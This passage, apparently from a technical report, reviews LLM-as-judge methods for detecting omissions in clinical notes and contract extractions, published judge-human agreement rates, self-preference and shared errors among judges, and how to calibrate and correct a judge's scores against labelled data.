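Paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Four of the judges were not instructed to look for omissions, so results near 0.5 are expected for them. The other four were instructed to do so and still reached only 0.54 to 0.63. Even the scored judge that checked both criteria gave the two notes in a pair the same score 63% of the time when run once.

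None of the eight was usable on single notes. Those that flagged many omissions also flagged about a third of the clean notes, and the others flagged almost nothing. With a Gemini model, paired discrimination was 0.95 and 0.96 for added or altered content and 0.55 and 0.68 for omissions, a similar gap. But one of the two Gemini judges flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of the clean ones, so single-note results depend partly on the model.

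### Why "and complete" doesn't help much

Asking the yes/no judge that ran once to check completeness as well mainly made it more likely to report a problem, whether or not there was one. Detection rose from 9.6% to 40.3%, but false alarms also rose, from 8.9% to 31.8%.

A second test shows this more clearly. Fox and colleagues took 300 medical texts from an existing collection. About half of the texts contained one wrong statement, and none had an omission. Adding "AND complete" and a clause about omissions to the prompt made the judge flag 96.8% of the flawed texts, up from 87.8%, and 72.9% of the correct texts, up from 52.8%. AUROC stayed at about 0.8, so the judge was no better at telling the two kinds of text apart.

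Rewording the judge's instructions sometimes helps. The instructions for the team's own commercial faithfulness judge included a line stating that omissions are not errors. Deleting that line lowered detection from 16.4% to 13.1%, but replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection to 25.6%. The false alarm rate was 12.1% with all three wordings, so about one clean note in eight would still go to a reviewer unnecessarily.

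### Listing the facts, then checking each one

The pipeline that Fox and colleagues designed replaces the open question "is anything missing?" with a closed question about each fact:

1. A model reads the transcript, without the note, and lists the clinically important facts. There were about 39 per consultation.
2. A second call drops unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral. About 38 remained.
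3. A judge reads the note and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent.
4. Another call looks again for the absent facts. It can overturn a verdict only by quoting the note, and a program confirms that the quotation is really there. In one test, this step overturned 79 of 299 verdicts.
5. A program flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

A simpler version uses only the first step and a present-or-absent check. Its paired discrimination was 0.786 on the 131 omission pairs held out for the final test. The best of the eight judges scored between 0.531 and 0.649 over three runs on the same pairs.

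Having the list explains only about a third of the gain. When an ordinary judge received the list but still gave one overall score, paired discrimination rose from 0.570 to 0.634. The rest came with a separate verdict on each fact.

Averaging those verdicts into a coverage score loses much of the benefit. With 38 facts, one omission barely changes the average, which was 95.3% for clean notes and 92.9% for flawed ones. When each method flagged 2.1% of clean notes, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of omissions and the rule in step 5 caught 20.6%. Average coverage suits comparing extractors over many documents, but whether to review a single record should depend on which values are missing.

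The list also has to be selective. Fox and colleagues tried a simpler, Ragas-style method with about 62 unaudited facts per consultation. It flagged 98.7% of clean notes, because no real note includes everything that was said. Its coverage score still ranked the held-out pairs well, at 0.801.

The benchmark could favour the pipeline, because the pipeline finds omissions much as the team built the answer key, and the same model extracts the facts in both. The simpler recipe's result helps to answer this objection, since it used other prompts and another model for extraction and did just as well on pairs. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best of the eight judges disagreed, without knowing which judgment came from which, and agreed with the pipeline every time. But the physician is one of the authors, and the authors work at Composo, which sells evaluation tools.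 They have released the benchmark, the judgments made on it and the prompts.

### The pipeline and the evolved prompt

The prompt that the optimiser GEPA evolved follows the same list-then-check procedure in a single call. With reasoning off, as it was during the search, the model using this prompt flagged 23.0% of omission notes and 21.9% of clean ones. With a large reasoning budget, the model gave most clean notes 10 out of 10, so any lower score could count as a flag.

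| | Per-fact pipeline | Evolved prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Notes with the fact restated elsewhere flagged | 0 of 57 | 4 of 57 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reviewer gets | The missing fact, its severity and a quotation | A score below 10 |

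The evolved prompt finds more omissions than the pipeline, but its false-alarm rate is more than twice as high. Neither method is easy to adjust to match the other. With a threshold one point lower, the evolved prompt flagged only 14.3% of omission notes and 0.9% of clean ones. When the pipeline also counted supporting facts, it flagged 59.0% of omission notes but 35.7% of clean ones.

The difference in cost is probably smaller than it looks. The evolved prompt's 36.9% comes from a majority vote over three runs, but $0.046 appears to be the price of one call. The vote would therefore cost about $0.14. The pipeline's cost also falls to $0.14 per note when several notes share one consultation's fact list. Single runs of the evolved prompt did about as well as the vote, flagging 38.6 to 41.0% of omission notes and 6.2 to 9.8% of clean ones.

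The pipeline's flags are more useful to a reviewer, who can check for a missing penicillin allergy much faster than they can reread a whole note. The evolved prompt asks the judge for a list of omissions as well as a score, but the study used only the score.

Reasoning accounts for some of the evolved prompt's success, and its value varied by prompt:

| Judge, on the held-out omission pairs | Reasoning off | High reasoning |
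|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, faithfulness and completeness | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| The same, with the pipeline's fact list | 0.634 | 0.699 |
| Detailed prompt written by hand | 0.635 | 0.649 |
| Evolved prompt | 0.546 | 0.669 |
| Cheaper pipeline, one verdict per fact | 0.786 | not tested |

With reasoning on, the plain prompt ranked pairs as well as the evolved one, so the evolved prompt's advantage is that it leads the judge to give clean notes a 10. The study didn't test whether the plain prompt would do the same. However much it reasoned, a judge that gave a single overall score did worse than one that gave separate verdicts.

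The pipeline's separate verdicts are poor at detecting added or altered content. Its coverage score reached only 0.661 on such content, below all eight ordinary judges, because adding an invented statement removes no facts. A system that scores coverage this way still needs a separate faithfulness check. The evolved prompt scored 0.978 on the same content.

### Restated facts and real notes

Both methods failed when a fact was missing from its main place but restated elsewhere. In one example, a finding is missing from the examination section, but the clinician's impression still refers to it. Passing such a note is defensible because the information is still there, but in 55 of 61 such pairs, the surviving statement was under a different heading, where someone reading only the examination section wouldn't see it. Fox and colleagues suggest scoring each section separately.

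Neither method's threshold carried over to real notes. The team ran both on 261 notes from three commercial scribes, including 87 in which a panel of models had verified an omission:

| Method, on real notes | Omission notes flagged | Other notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, original rule | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Evolved prompt, original threshold | 85.1% | 44.2% |
| Evolved prompt, new threshold | 32.2% | 5.2% |
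| Best of the eight judges, original threshold | 29.9% | 9.8% |

Some of the "other" notes probably have omissions that the panel missed, so the rates for those notes overstate the false alarms. Real notes also leave out more than a repaired note with one planted error. With a new threshold set on real notes, the evolved prompt was better than the ordinary judge, but by less than on the constructed notes. Any team using the method would need to set its own threshold in the same way. The pipeline's flags were still informative, and in 34 of the 45 notes it correctly flagged, it identified the fact that the panel had verified.

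None of these rates applies directly to structured extraction. The study included no structured fields, and a clinical note is free text that can legitimately leave things out. Some of these difficulties disappear in a schema record, because a program can detect empty fields and each value has only one proper place.

### Measuring omission by likelihood

The *COVERAGE-TRACE* method of Karkehabadi and colleagues relies on a model's probabilities instead of a judge's verdict. For example, an evaluator changes "three quarters of primary schools" to "two thirds" in the source, keeps the summary fixed, and has a language model calculate the summary's probability in both cases:

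dependence = average log-probability per token with the original source − average log-probability per token with the altered source

The difference should be positive if the summary mentions three quarters and close to zero if it doesn't.

The test used 80 pairs of meeting summaries, each with one summary that included the fact and one that left it out. Averaging the score over up to three replacements for each fact gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 across four models, compared with 0.64 for the best text-only method tested. When the researchers used alterations meant for other examples as a control, AUROC fell to between 0.53 and 0.55, which suggests that the score responds to the chosen fact.

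The score also depends on wording, so AUROC with a single replacement fell to about 0.6 after adjustment for paraphrase. The researchers didn't report an adjusted figure for the averaged version. Some of the "omissions" were only vaguer wording, such as "a large share" for "three quarters". An automated check found construction defects in 12 of the 80 pairs, but removing those pairs hardly changed the results.

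The method is of little use for the contract. Someone first has to identify the fact to alter, and once they have found the 90-day notice clause, they can already see from the null in the record that the extraction missed it. The method could be more useful for a free-text field such as "summary of obligations", but only with a model that reports token probabilities.

### The contract's empty fields

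The contract record has three nulls, of which two are omissions and one is rightly empty. Asking whether the record is complete would repeat the open question that worked so badly on clinical notes. The schema allows a separate question for each empty field:

| Empty field | Question about the contract | Judge's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period | How much notice must a party give to end the contract? | "Either party may terminate on 90 days' written notice" | Omission |
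| Liability cap | What is the most a party can owe in damages? | "Total liability shall not exceed EUR 500,000" | Omission |
| Late-payment interest | What interest is due on late payments? | Not stated | Rightly empty |

To find what the extraction left out, the judge needs the whole contract. It must either quote a sentence or answer "not stated", and a program then checks that each quotation is in the contract. The field's description should make clear that a 90-day notice for price changes doesn't count.

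Checking a quotation takes seconds, but verifying "not stated" requires reading the contract. If the judge overlooked the liability clause, it would find seven required values instead of eight, and strict coverage would rise from 5/8 (62.5%) to 5/7 (71%). Coverage measured without a reference is therefore too high whenever the judge misses the same clause as the extractor. Asking the judge a second time, with the contract split differently, may catch some of these cases.

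The fields also solve the problem of restated facts. If the renewal field said "automatic unless either party gives 90 days' notice", a judge reading the whole record could easily conclude that the notice period was there, but a program that checks the notice field would still find a null.

### Open lists and shared blind spots

A fixed schema lists the single-value fields to check, but not the items that belong in a list. The contract's annex has three deliveries, and the extractor missed the first. The schema specifies only a list of deliveries, so a person or a program has to work out how many there should be. A model can list the expected deliveries, but it may miss the same one.

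In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder it is for models to list items than to judge them. They gave models 15 words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". With reasoning off, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reached an F1 of 0.93 when judging one word at a time but only 0.67 when listing all the words that fitted. Models reviewing a finished list also detected planted extra items six to seven times as often as planted omissions. The difference was smaller after subtracting false alarms on correct lists, with adjusted rates on the word lists of 0.30 for extra items and 0.09 for omissions.

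Reasoning nearly closed the gap in listing, raising GPT-5.1's score to 0.98 on both tasks. Even small models scored at least 0.98 when they wrote the rule as a short program and let the program pick the words. Both methods depend on a clear rule. When models had to write tests for code from a description, no such rule was available, and reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.8 but not GPT-5.1.

Lists extracted from contracts also differ in how clear the rule for inclusion is. "Every row of the delivery table" is a clear rule, so a reasoning model should list the rows well if the table is legible, and a program may be able to count them. "Every obligation of the supplier" requires a judgement about what counts as an obligation, so two careful lawyers might produce different lists.

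A model-made checklist can be very good, with 646 of 650 facts recovered, but that result came from scripted consultations. When Fox and colleagues used real recordings with garbled speech, 19 of their first 57 fact sheets still had material errors after a round of revision. Changing the prompt and the input, and adding a rule for deleting doubtful items, reduced this to 4. Scanned contracts could cause similar problems.

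The worst case is a checklist with the same gaps as the record. If the extractor stops reading a long table at page 30 and the same model makes the checklist, the later rows may be missing from both, and measured coverage will then be 100%. Using a different model for the checklist reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since both models can misread a faint scan or an unusual layout.

Evidence that doesn't depend on a model's list is safer. If the contract states a total delivery value of EUR 4,710, a program can add up the two extracted rows and get EUR 2,310. It can then report that EUR 2,400 is missing, which is the value of the first delivery (200 pallets at EUR 12). A program can also search the contract for every date and amount and ask the judge which belong in the record. Where a list has no total, row numbers or other pattern to check against, people have to make the list themselves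 for a sample of contracts.

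## How far judges agree with people on extraction tasks

Published rates of agreement between judges and people on extraction tasks range from below 50% to almost 100%. Much of that variation comes from how each study defined agreement, and the rest comes from differences in the documents, the people and the judges.

### From 48% to 99.8%

The lowest figures come from Laskar and colleagues, who tested eight small or cheap models, most of them from 2024, as judges of relations extracted from biomedical texts. Each judge received the text, the reference and the extractor's output, and had to return how many extracted relations were correct and how many there were in total. Its answer counted only if both numbers matched the human ones. The best judge, GPT-4o mini, matched both on 48%, 59% and 53% of items in the three datasets. No other judge reached 50% on any of them.

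The judges had trouble partly because the extractors had answered in unstructured text, where it isn't obvious how many relations a line such as "High dose inhaled salbutamol: tremor, palpitations" contains. When GPT-4 Turbo returned its relations as JSON instead, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 48 to 70% on the dataset of chemicals and diseases. Across all eight judges, the gain averaged 23 points on that dataset but only 4 on each of the other two. A program could also count the relations in JSON, which would leave the judge only one number to work out.

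Nobody appears to have published a rerun with newer judges. Fine-tuning did improve one of the older judges, Qwen 2.5 7B. After training on 500 human-checked items from the chemical-disease dataset, it scored 76% on drugs and their targets, up from 62% and higher than any judge without such training.

At the other extreme, two journalists accepted almost all of the model judges' scores in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge Models for 5W1H Extraction Evaluation* (Cassola-Bacallao, Morales-Donaire and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 319 extractions of who, what, when, where, why and how from Spanish news. They scored each extraction from 1 to 5 on six criteria, using the article as the source. The journalists then read each score with its justification and rated how far they agreed with it. They accepted 98.1% of GPT-4.1's scores, 98.6% of Gemini's and 99.8%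 of Claude's. The lowest acceptance rate for any single criterion was 91.2%, for GPT-4.1 on completeness. The study's kappa of 0.67 measures the journalists' agreement with each other on a sample of 100, not their agreement with the judges.

*Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?* (Plum, Bernardy and Ranasinghe, 2026) used Luxembourgish sentences in which software had labelled the people, places, organisations and dates. A judge had to decide whether to keep or discard each sentence. Two native speakers did the same for 500 sentences. They agreed on 414 (kappa 0.66) and settled the rest by discussion. GPT-5 matched their final decisions on 405 (kappa 0.62).

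The two annotators agreed with each other on 414 sentences, whereas GPT-5 matched their final answer on 405, so the two counts aren't directly comparable. Since the only options were keep and discard, exactly one annotator matched the final answer in each of the 86 disagreements. The average annotator therefore matched it on 457 sentences, or 91%, compared with 81% for GPT-5. The annotators had the advantage of setting that answer themselves, so the true gap is probably smaller than ten points, but it is larger than the difference between 405 and 414 suggests.

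### Counting and accepting

Laskar's annotators scored the extractions themselves, and the judge had to match their scores. The Spanish journalists started from the judge's score and only had to find it acceptable, so a person who might have given an extraction a 5 can easily accept a 4 with a sensible explanation.

The judges' scores suggest this happened. The rank correlation between Claude's and Gemini's scores was only 0.52, and the highest for any two judges was 0.68. The journalists accepted nearly everything from all three judges, so they must sometimes have accepted different scores for the same extraction. They were also co-authors of the study, which the study lists as a limitation.

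People reject some of a judge's verdicts when they review them. *GRID* (2026), which builds knowledge graphs from reports on cyber threats, also had people review a judge's verdicts. They agreed with 81% of those on whether an extracted relation was right and 91% of those on whether the extractor had found a reference relation. A verdict of right or wrong on a single relation is probably easier to reject than a score of 4 out of 5.

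Counting is also a strict test. Suppose a judge assesses each relation correctly 90% of the time and a text has five of them. If its errors are independent, it gets all five right in 59% of such texts (0.9⁵). Some errors cancel out in a count, so its score would be slightly higher, but a judge that is wrong on one relation in ten could still score near the best result Laskar and colleagues found.

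Correlation is a lenient test of whether a judge agrees with people. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025), 54 models and three people graded 1,994 answers against reference answers. For 36 models, the correlation with the average human grade was at least 0.80. Only 27 of those 36 also had a kappa with the individual annotators that was near or above the annotators' agreement with each other (0.80). A consistently harsh judge can pass the first test and fail the second, because subtracting the same amount from every grade can lower kappa but doesn't change the correlation.

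GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B were judges in both this study and the biomedical one. Each had a correlation of 0.80 with people in this study, but Llama matched the human counts on only 29 to 37% of the biomedical items. The measures differ too much to compare directly, but the age of the models can't fully explain the low biomedical figures.

### The share of easy items

Raw agreement depends heavily on how many of the extracted values are right. In a batch of 100 values of which 90 are right, a judge that accepts everything reaches 90%. A judge that does real work, catching 8 of the 10 wrong values but also rejecting 8 right ones, agrees on 82 + 8 values, which is 90% as well. The table also shows both judges on a harder batch, with the working judge making errors at the same rates:

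| Judge | Right and wrong values | Agreement | Kappa | Wrong values caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 and 10 | 90% | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| Checks each value | 90 and 10 | 90% | 0.56 | 8 of 10 |
| Accepts everything | 45 and 55 | 45% | 0 | 0 of 55 |
| Checks each value | 45 and 55 | 85% | 0.70 | 44 of 55 |

Kappa distinguishes the two judges, but it also depends on the batch. The working judge is equally good on both batches, yet its kappa is higher and its raw agreement lower on the harder one.

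In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and three people judged whether a quoted passage supported each of 1,000 relations extracted from climate papers. Gemini agreed with the human majority 97.7% of the time, but accepting every relation would have given about 94% agreement, because about 94% of them were right. The kappa of 0.80 is more informative because it corrects for chance agreement. If Gemini's 23 disagreements were split evenly between wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting relations, this kappa implies that it caught about 50 of the roughly 60 wrong ones.

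In *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with people on 96.6% of answers. This was slightly less often than Gemini did on the climate relations, yet Claude's kappa was 0.93 because right and wrong answers were about equally common.

When almost every item gets the same label, kappa can be low even for raters who rarely disagree. The Spanish journalists also rated the judges' explanations, and they agreed 97% of the time. Nearly all of those ratings were "Precise and Useful", so chance agreement was 95.1% and kappa was only 0.39. The sample had too few bad explanations to show whether the journalists could recognise one.

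### References, languages and subjects

A reference makes judging easier, although the judges in the biomedical study all had one and still did poorly. Laskar and colleagues also ran GPT-4o without the reference on the chemical-disease relations in JSON. Its root-mean-square error, a typical distance from the human counts that gives extra weight to large misses, was 1.53 relations. With the reference, seven of the eight cheaper judges had smaller errors, from 0.60 to 1.28.

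The Luxembourgish study shows how widely judges can differ in a language with little training data. Kappa with the annotators was 0.62 for GPT-5, 0.40 to 0.47 for three mid-ranking models, −0.05 for Llama 3.3 8B and −0.29 for Gemma 3 27B. The annotators approved 182 of the 500 sentences. Gemma matched their decisions on 177 sentences, fewer than the 318 it would have matched by discarding everything. It discarded all 60 sentences that correctly had no labels, apparently treating the absence of names as an error. GPT-5 handled those sentences almost perfectly but discarded every approved sentence that contained a "miscellaneous" entity. A single kappa doesn't show which kinds of sentence a judge gets wrong, so a contract team should check its judge's errors field by field.

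Spanish news was easier because Spanish is well represented in training data and the facts usually need no specialist. Medieval Hebrew commentary has neither advantage. *Selective Reception* (Miller, Baumgarten and colleagues, 2026) used models to extract relations between concepts from commentaries on Nachmanides, a thirteenth-century rabbi. Two experts agreed on which relations were correct with a kappa of only 0.18. On 60 relations where the experts did agree, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.35 with them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which produced the study's reported scores, reached 0.04. The experts rejected 44% of relations labelled "symbolizes" but only 12% of those labelled "associatedWith", so the difficulty was mostly in choosing an interpretation.

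Judges agree with people much more closely on technical documents with explicit steps. *Supporting System Testing with a Multi-Agent LLM-based Framework for Knowledge Graph Extraction* (2026) extracted test procedures for network switches and found a kappa of 0.72 to 0.80 between the judge and people.

| Study | What people and the judge compared | Raw agreement | Kappa, judge and people | Kappa, people |
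|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laskar and colleagues, best judge | Two counts per text | 48–59% | | |
| Miller and colleagues | Relations, right or wrong | | 0.04 and 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Plum and colleagues, GPT-5 | Sentences, keep or discard | 81% | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| *GRID* | The judge's verdict, accept or reject | 81% and 91% | | |
| Tan and colleagues | Pairs of values, four labels | 85% | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Acharya and colleagues | Relations, supported or not | 95–96% | 0.64–0.70 | 0.62–0.69 |
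| Cassola-Bacallao and colleagues | The judge's score, accept or reject | 98–99.8% | | 0.67 |

The raw agreement figures in the third column come from tests too different to rank the judges by. Kappa is somewhat more comparable. It mostly rises and falls with the agreement between people, because a judge has little to agree with when people disagree about what a correct extraction is. Kappa also depends on the strength of the judge. In the entity-matching study by Ravideshik and Kejriwal, kappa with people rose from 0.74 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.7.

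### Which people the judge agrees with

Even a precise agreement figure applies only to the people who took part. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reanalysed SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated on four qualities. Qwen 2.5 32B judged all the summaries. Its scores had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average rating, depending on the quality, and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers' average.

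The crowdworkers' ratings were consistent, so random clicking doesn't explain the judge's low agreement with them. One crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four. The experts' ratings predicted the crowd's no better than the judge's did. From the smallest Qwen judge to one 64 times its size, the average correlation with experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.05. The crowd's ratings depended partly on which article a summary came from and hardly at all on which system had written it, so the crowd seems to have been rating something other than the quality of the summarising.

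The reason for the split is unknown. The experts rated in two rounds and saw one another's scores before the second, so the groups differed in how they rated as well as in who they were. The evidence also comes from a single dataset of summaries, and few other datasets include ratings of the same items from two separate groups.

A judge's measured agreement with the same group of experts can depend on what counts as a match. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found a median agreement of 83% across 13 studies. In one of them, the judge matched at least one expert on 83% of items but the majority of experts on only 51%. Matching at least one expert is much easier because the judge has more than one acceptable answer whenever the experts disagree.

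For most fields of the contract, it hardly matters who labels the test set. A clerk and a lawyer should both read the annual fee as EUR 48,000. But they may well disagree about whether "automatic" is an adequate extraction of a renewal clause with three exceptions. If a clerk labels the test set and a lawyer uses the data, high agreement between the judge and the clerk is weak evidence that the lawyer can rely on the judge.

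### Preference for a model's own output

Judges may also favour output from their own model or related models. Zheng and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023, but this bias is hard to measure because a model that rates its own answers higher may also write better ones. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews several studies from 2025 that tried to separate bias from real differences in quality, for example by using tasks whose answers can be checked.

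*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for judges in several languages, measures self-preference by subtracting both human opinion and the leniency of judges in general. To apply this to extraction, suppose people accept 90% of an extractor's values, a judge from the same family accepts 96%, and unrelated judges accept 93%. The related judge is 6 points more lenient than people, but unrelated judges are also 3 points more lenient, which leaves 3 points of self-preference. In the benchmark's own comparisons, self-preference was positive for most pairs of related judge and generator.

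In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of this bias, so the judges were evidently responding to something in the text. One possible cause is familiarity, since a model's own phrasing is more predictable to it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs that were about equally predictable to the judge. On a ratio where 1 means no self-preference, the most predictable quarter of outputs still scored 1.48 for programming tasks but only 1.03 for health conversations. Familiarity could therefore account for most of the self-preference in health conversations, but not in programming tasks.

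Not every study finds that judges favor models from their own family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared three models' answers to the same questions, subtracting the human scores and the average effect of unrelated judges. The remaining preference was between −0.035 and +0.028 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero.

All of this evidence comes from written answers, and an extracted date or amount has little style for a judge to prefer. The climate study allows a rough check because Gemini both extracted the relations and judged them. Gemini rated 98.96% of the relations in the final graph as correct, and people rated 99.0% (625 of 631) as correct in the part of their sample that had passed the same filters. These rates show no sign that Gemini favoured its own output, although they could match even if it wrongly accepted some relations and wrongly rejected others. When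 one model does both jobs in extraction, the greater risk is probably that it misreads the same clause twice.

### Errors that judges share

Using a judge from another company reduces that danger less than one might expect. Rao and Callison-Burch found that three language-model judges, made by OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors. The sample was 84 errors, 12 from each of seven graded test sets. More expensive models from the same companies repeated 95%. When Perplexity's Decider replaced Jev, the original three judges repeated 86.5% of the errors, compared with the 48% expected if errors were independent.

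On all seven test sets, the judges also agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Some of this could come from noise in the labels or from conventions that the human raters knew but the rubric left out. But the judges repeated Jev's errors on items where the human raters were unanimous. Horn and Keuper found similarly close agreement among judges of extracted tables. In the Luxembourgish study, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini gave identical verdicts on all 500 sentences, so using both would have added nothing.

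A standard formula converts the correlation between judges' errors into the number of independent judges that would provide as much evidence. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. On 1,000 items, all nine were right 290 times. All nine were wrong 51 times, but independent errors would have produced less than one such case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation of 0.206 among ten open-weight judges comparing pairs of answers, equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove the shared errors.

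Under the formula, the number of effective judges approaches a limit of 1/ρ as k grows. A thousand judges like the nine would therefore count as fewer than 2.6 independent judges, and a thousand like the ten would count as fewer than 4.9.

### What a panel can fix

A majority vote among several judges can correct errors that only one of them makes, such as a random slip, a quirk of one model or a preference for its own model family. Suppose each of three judges is wrong on 10% of values. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 2.8%. If all three share half of their errors and the rest are independent, the majority is wrong on 5.8%, and adding similar judges cannot reduce this below 5%.

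In practice the gain can be smaller still. Rao and Callison-Burch took the median of their judges' verdicts and found no test set on which the panel was clearly more accurate than its best member. A panel may still be useful when nobody knows in advance which member is best. If the panel includes a model from the extractor's family, a team can leave out that model's vote.

A split vote is a useful warning that at least one judge is wrong, and a person can then check the value. A unanimous vote can still be wrong. In the nine-judge study, the judges were all right or all wrong on 341 items, and up to 51 of those (15%) could have been unanimous mistakes. The true number may be lower, because judges can be wrong in different ways. Voting also can't fix a rubric that omits a convention or a reference that contains an error, because every judge works from the same text.

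Adding a different kind of evidence helps more than adding another judge of the same kind. For example, if a contract sets quarterly instalments of EUR 12,000, a program can calculate an annual fee of EUR 48,000 and reject an extracted value of EUR 84,000, even if every judge accepted it.

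## Checking a judge against labelled data and correcting its scores

Agreement rates measured on news stories or climate papers don't tell a company how often a judge errs on its own contracts. The company has to measure that itself, and it can then use the error rates to correct the judge's scores. A sound procedure has six steps:

1. Draw documents at random until the sample contains enough wrong values, ideally about 100.
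2. Have two people label each value as right or wrong from the document, without seeing the judge's verdicts or each other's labels.
3. Settle the disagreements, and record how many there were.
4. Run the judge on the same values. For each type of field, count the share of wrong values it accepts (the false-accept rate) and the share of right values it rejects (the false-reject rate).
5. Do the same for coverage, using known omissions and correctly empty fields.
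6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 after any change to the judge's model or prompt.

### Finding enough wrong values

If 95% of values are right, a random sample of 200 contains only about ten wrong ones. If the judge accepts four of those ten, its measured false-accept rate is 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 12% and 74%. If it accepts 40 of 100 wrong values, the range narrows to 30–50%.

Labelling more documents is the safest way to find wrong values, but it is expensive. Labelling mostly values that the judge rejected finds more errors per label, since many of those values are wrong, but it can make the judge's false-accept rate (the share of wrong values it accepts) look too low. Suppose that 828 of 1,000 values are right and 172 are wrong, and that the judge accepts 98% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. It accepts 880 values, 69 of them wrong, and rejects 120, 103 of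 them wrong. Someone who labels all 120 rejected values and 120 of the accepted ones will find 103 wrong values among the rejected and about nine among the accepted. The false-accept rate then appears to be 9/112, or 8%, instead of 40%.

Weighting the labels fixes this. Each label from the accepted group represents 880/120, or about 7.3, values. The nine wrong ones represent 66 values, so the corrected figure is 66/(66 + 103), or 39%.

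Planting errors, as in the crossed test of faithfulness and coverage, produces wrong values with less effort. But a planted error, such as an invented interest rate, may be easier to catch than the mistakes extractors really make, so a false-accept rate measured on planted errors may be too low.

### Labelling blind

Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) give a good example of careful labelling in *From Judgments to Issues*, where they used a language model to extract legal issues and citations from Italian tax-court decisions. Two experts with doctorates in tax law first discussed ten decisions together. They then labelled ten more separately and used the differences between their labels to finish the written guidelines. None of these 20 decisions was in the final test set of 50.

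Both experts labelled 20 of the 50 decisions, and each listed the issues in a decision before looking at the model's list. The two experts' lists matched with an F1 of 88.1% for issues and 97.1% for citations, which roughly limits how well any system can score against either expert.

Listing the answers first makes omissions visible. It also keeps people from accepting whatever they are shown, as the journalists who reviewed judges' scores seem to have done. People can check any later run against the list of correct values, whereas labels of "right" or "wrong" apply only to the run they were made for. This matters because a model's output can change between runs. When Piccioli and colleagues ran their model twice with identical settings, the issues from the two runs matched with an F1 of only 78.3%.

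An error rate pooled over all field types may not match the rate for any one type. If a judge accepts 10% of wrong company names and 70% of wrong renewal clauses, its pooled rate could be 40%, and that figure would change with the mix of errors even if the judge stayed the same. Rates from small samples are also uncertain. A judge that rejects all 20 wrong names in a sample could still accept up to about 14% of wrong names in general.

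### Resampling whole documents

Errors tend to cluster within documents. A faint scan can spoil six values in one contract, and a judge that misreads an amendment may incorrectly score every field the amendment changes. Ten values from one contract therefore carry less information than ten values from ten contracts, and a confidence interval that treats all values as independent is too narrow.

The usual remedy is a cluster bootstrap. A program draws 50 contracts with replacement from a sample of 50, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It includes all of a contract's values each time that contract is drawn, then recalculates the rate. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting rates as the interval.

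Piccioli and colleagues' model found 69.9% of the 73 issues that one expert had listed in court decisions. Resampling whole decisions 10,000 times gave an interval of 54.2 to 87.5%, which is 33 points wide. Treating the issues as independent would have given an interval of about 59 to 80%, only 21 points wide.

The formula for the effective number of judges also works for values within a document. Suppose errors in different fields of the same contract have a correlation of 0.2. Labelling all ten fields in 20 contracts gives 200 labels, equivalent to about 71 independent ones (200/(1 + 9 × 0.2)). Labelling two fields in each of 100 contracts also gives 200 labels, but these are equivalent to about 167 independent ones.

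### The correction

A judge's pass rate mixes right values that it accepts with wrong values that it accepts. If θ is the true share of right values, a the share of right values accepted and f the share of wrong values accepted, the observed pass rate p is:

p = θa + (1 − θ)f

Solving for θ gives the correction:

true pass rate = (observed rate − false-accept rate) / (true-accept rate − false-accept rate)

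The judge in the sampling example passes 88% of values, accepting 98% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones:

(0.88 − 0.40) / (0.98 − 0.40) = 0.48 / 0.58 = 82.8%

The raw score is too high because the judge accepts 69 wrong values but rejects only 17 right ones. With a much better extractor, the raw score would be too low. If 99% of values were right, for example, the same judge would pass only 97.4%. The two kinds of error cancel when 95.2% of values are right.

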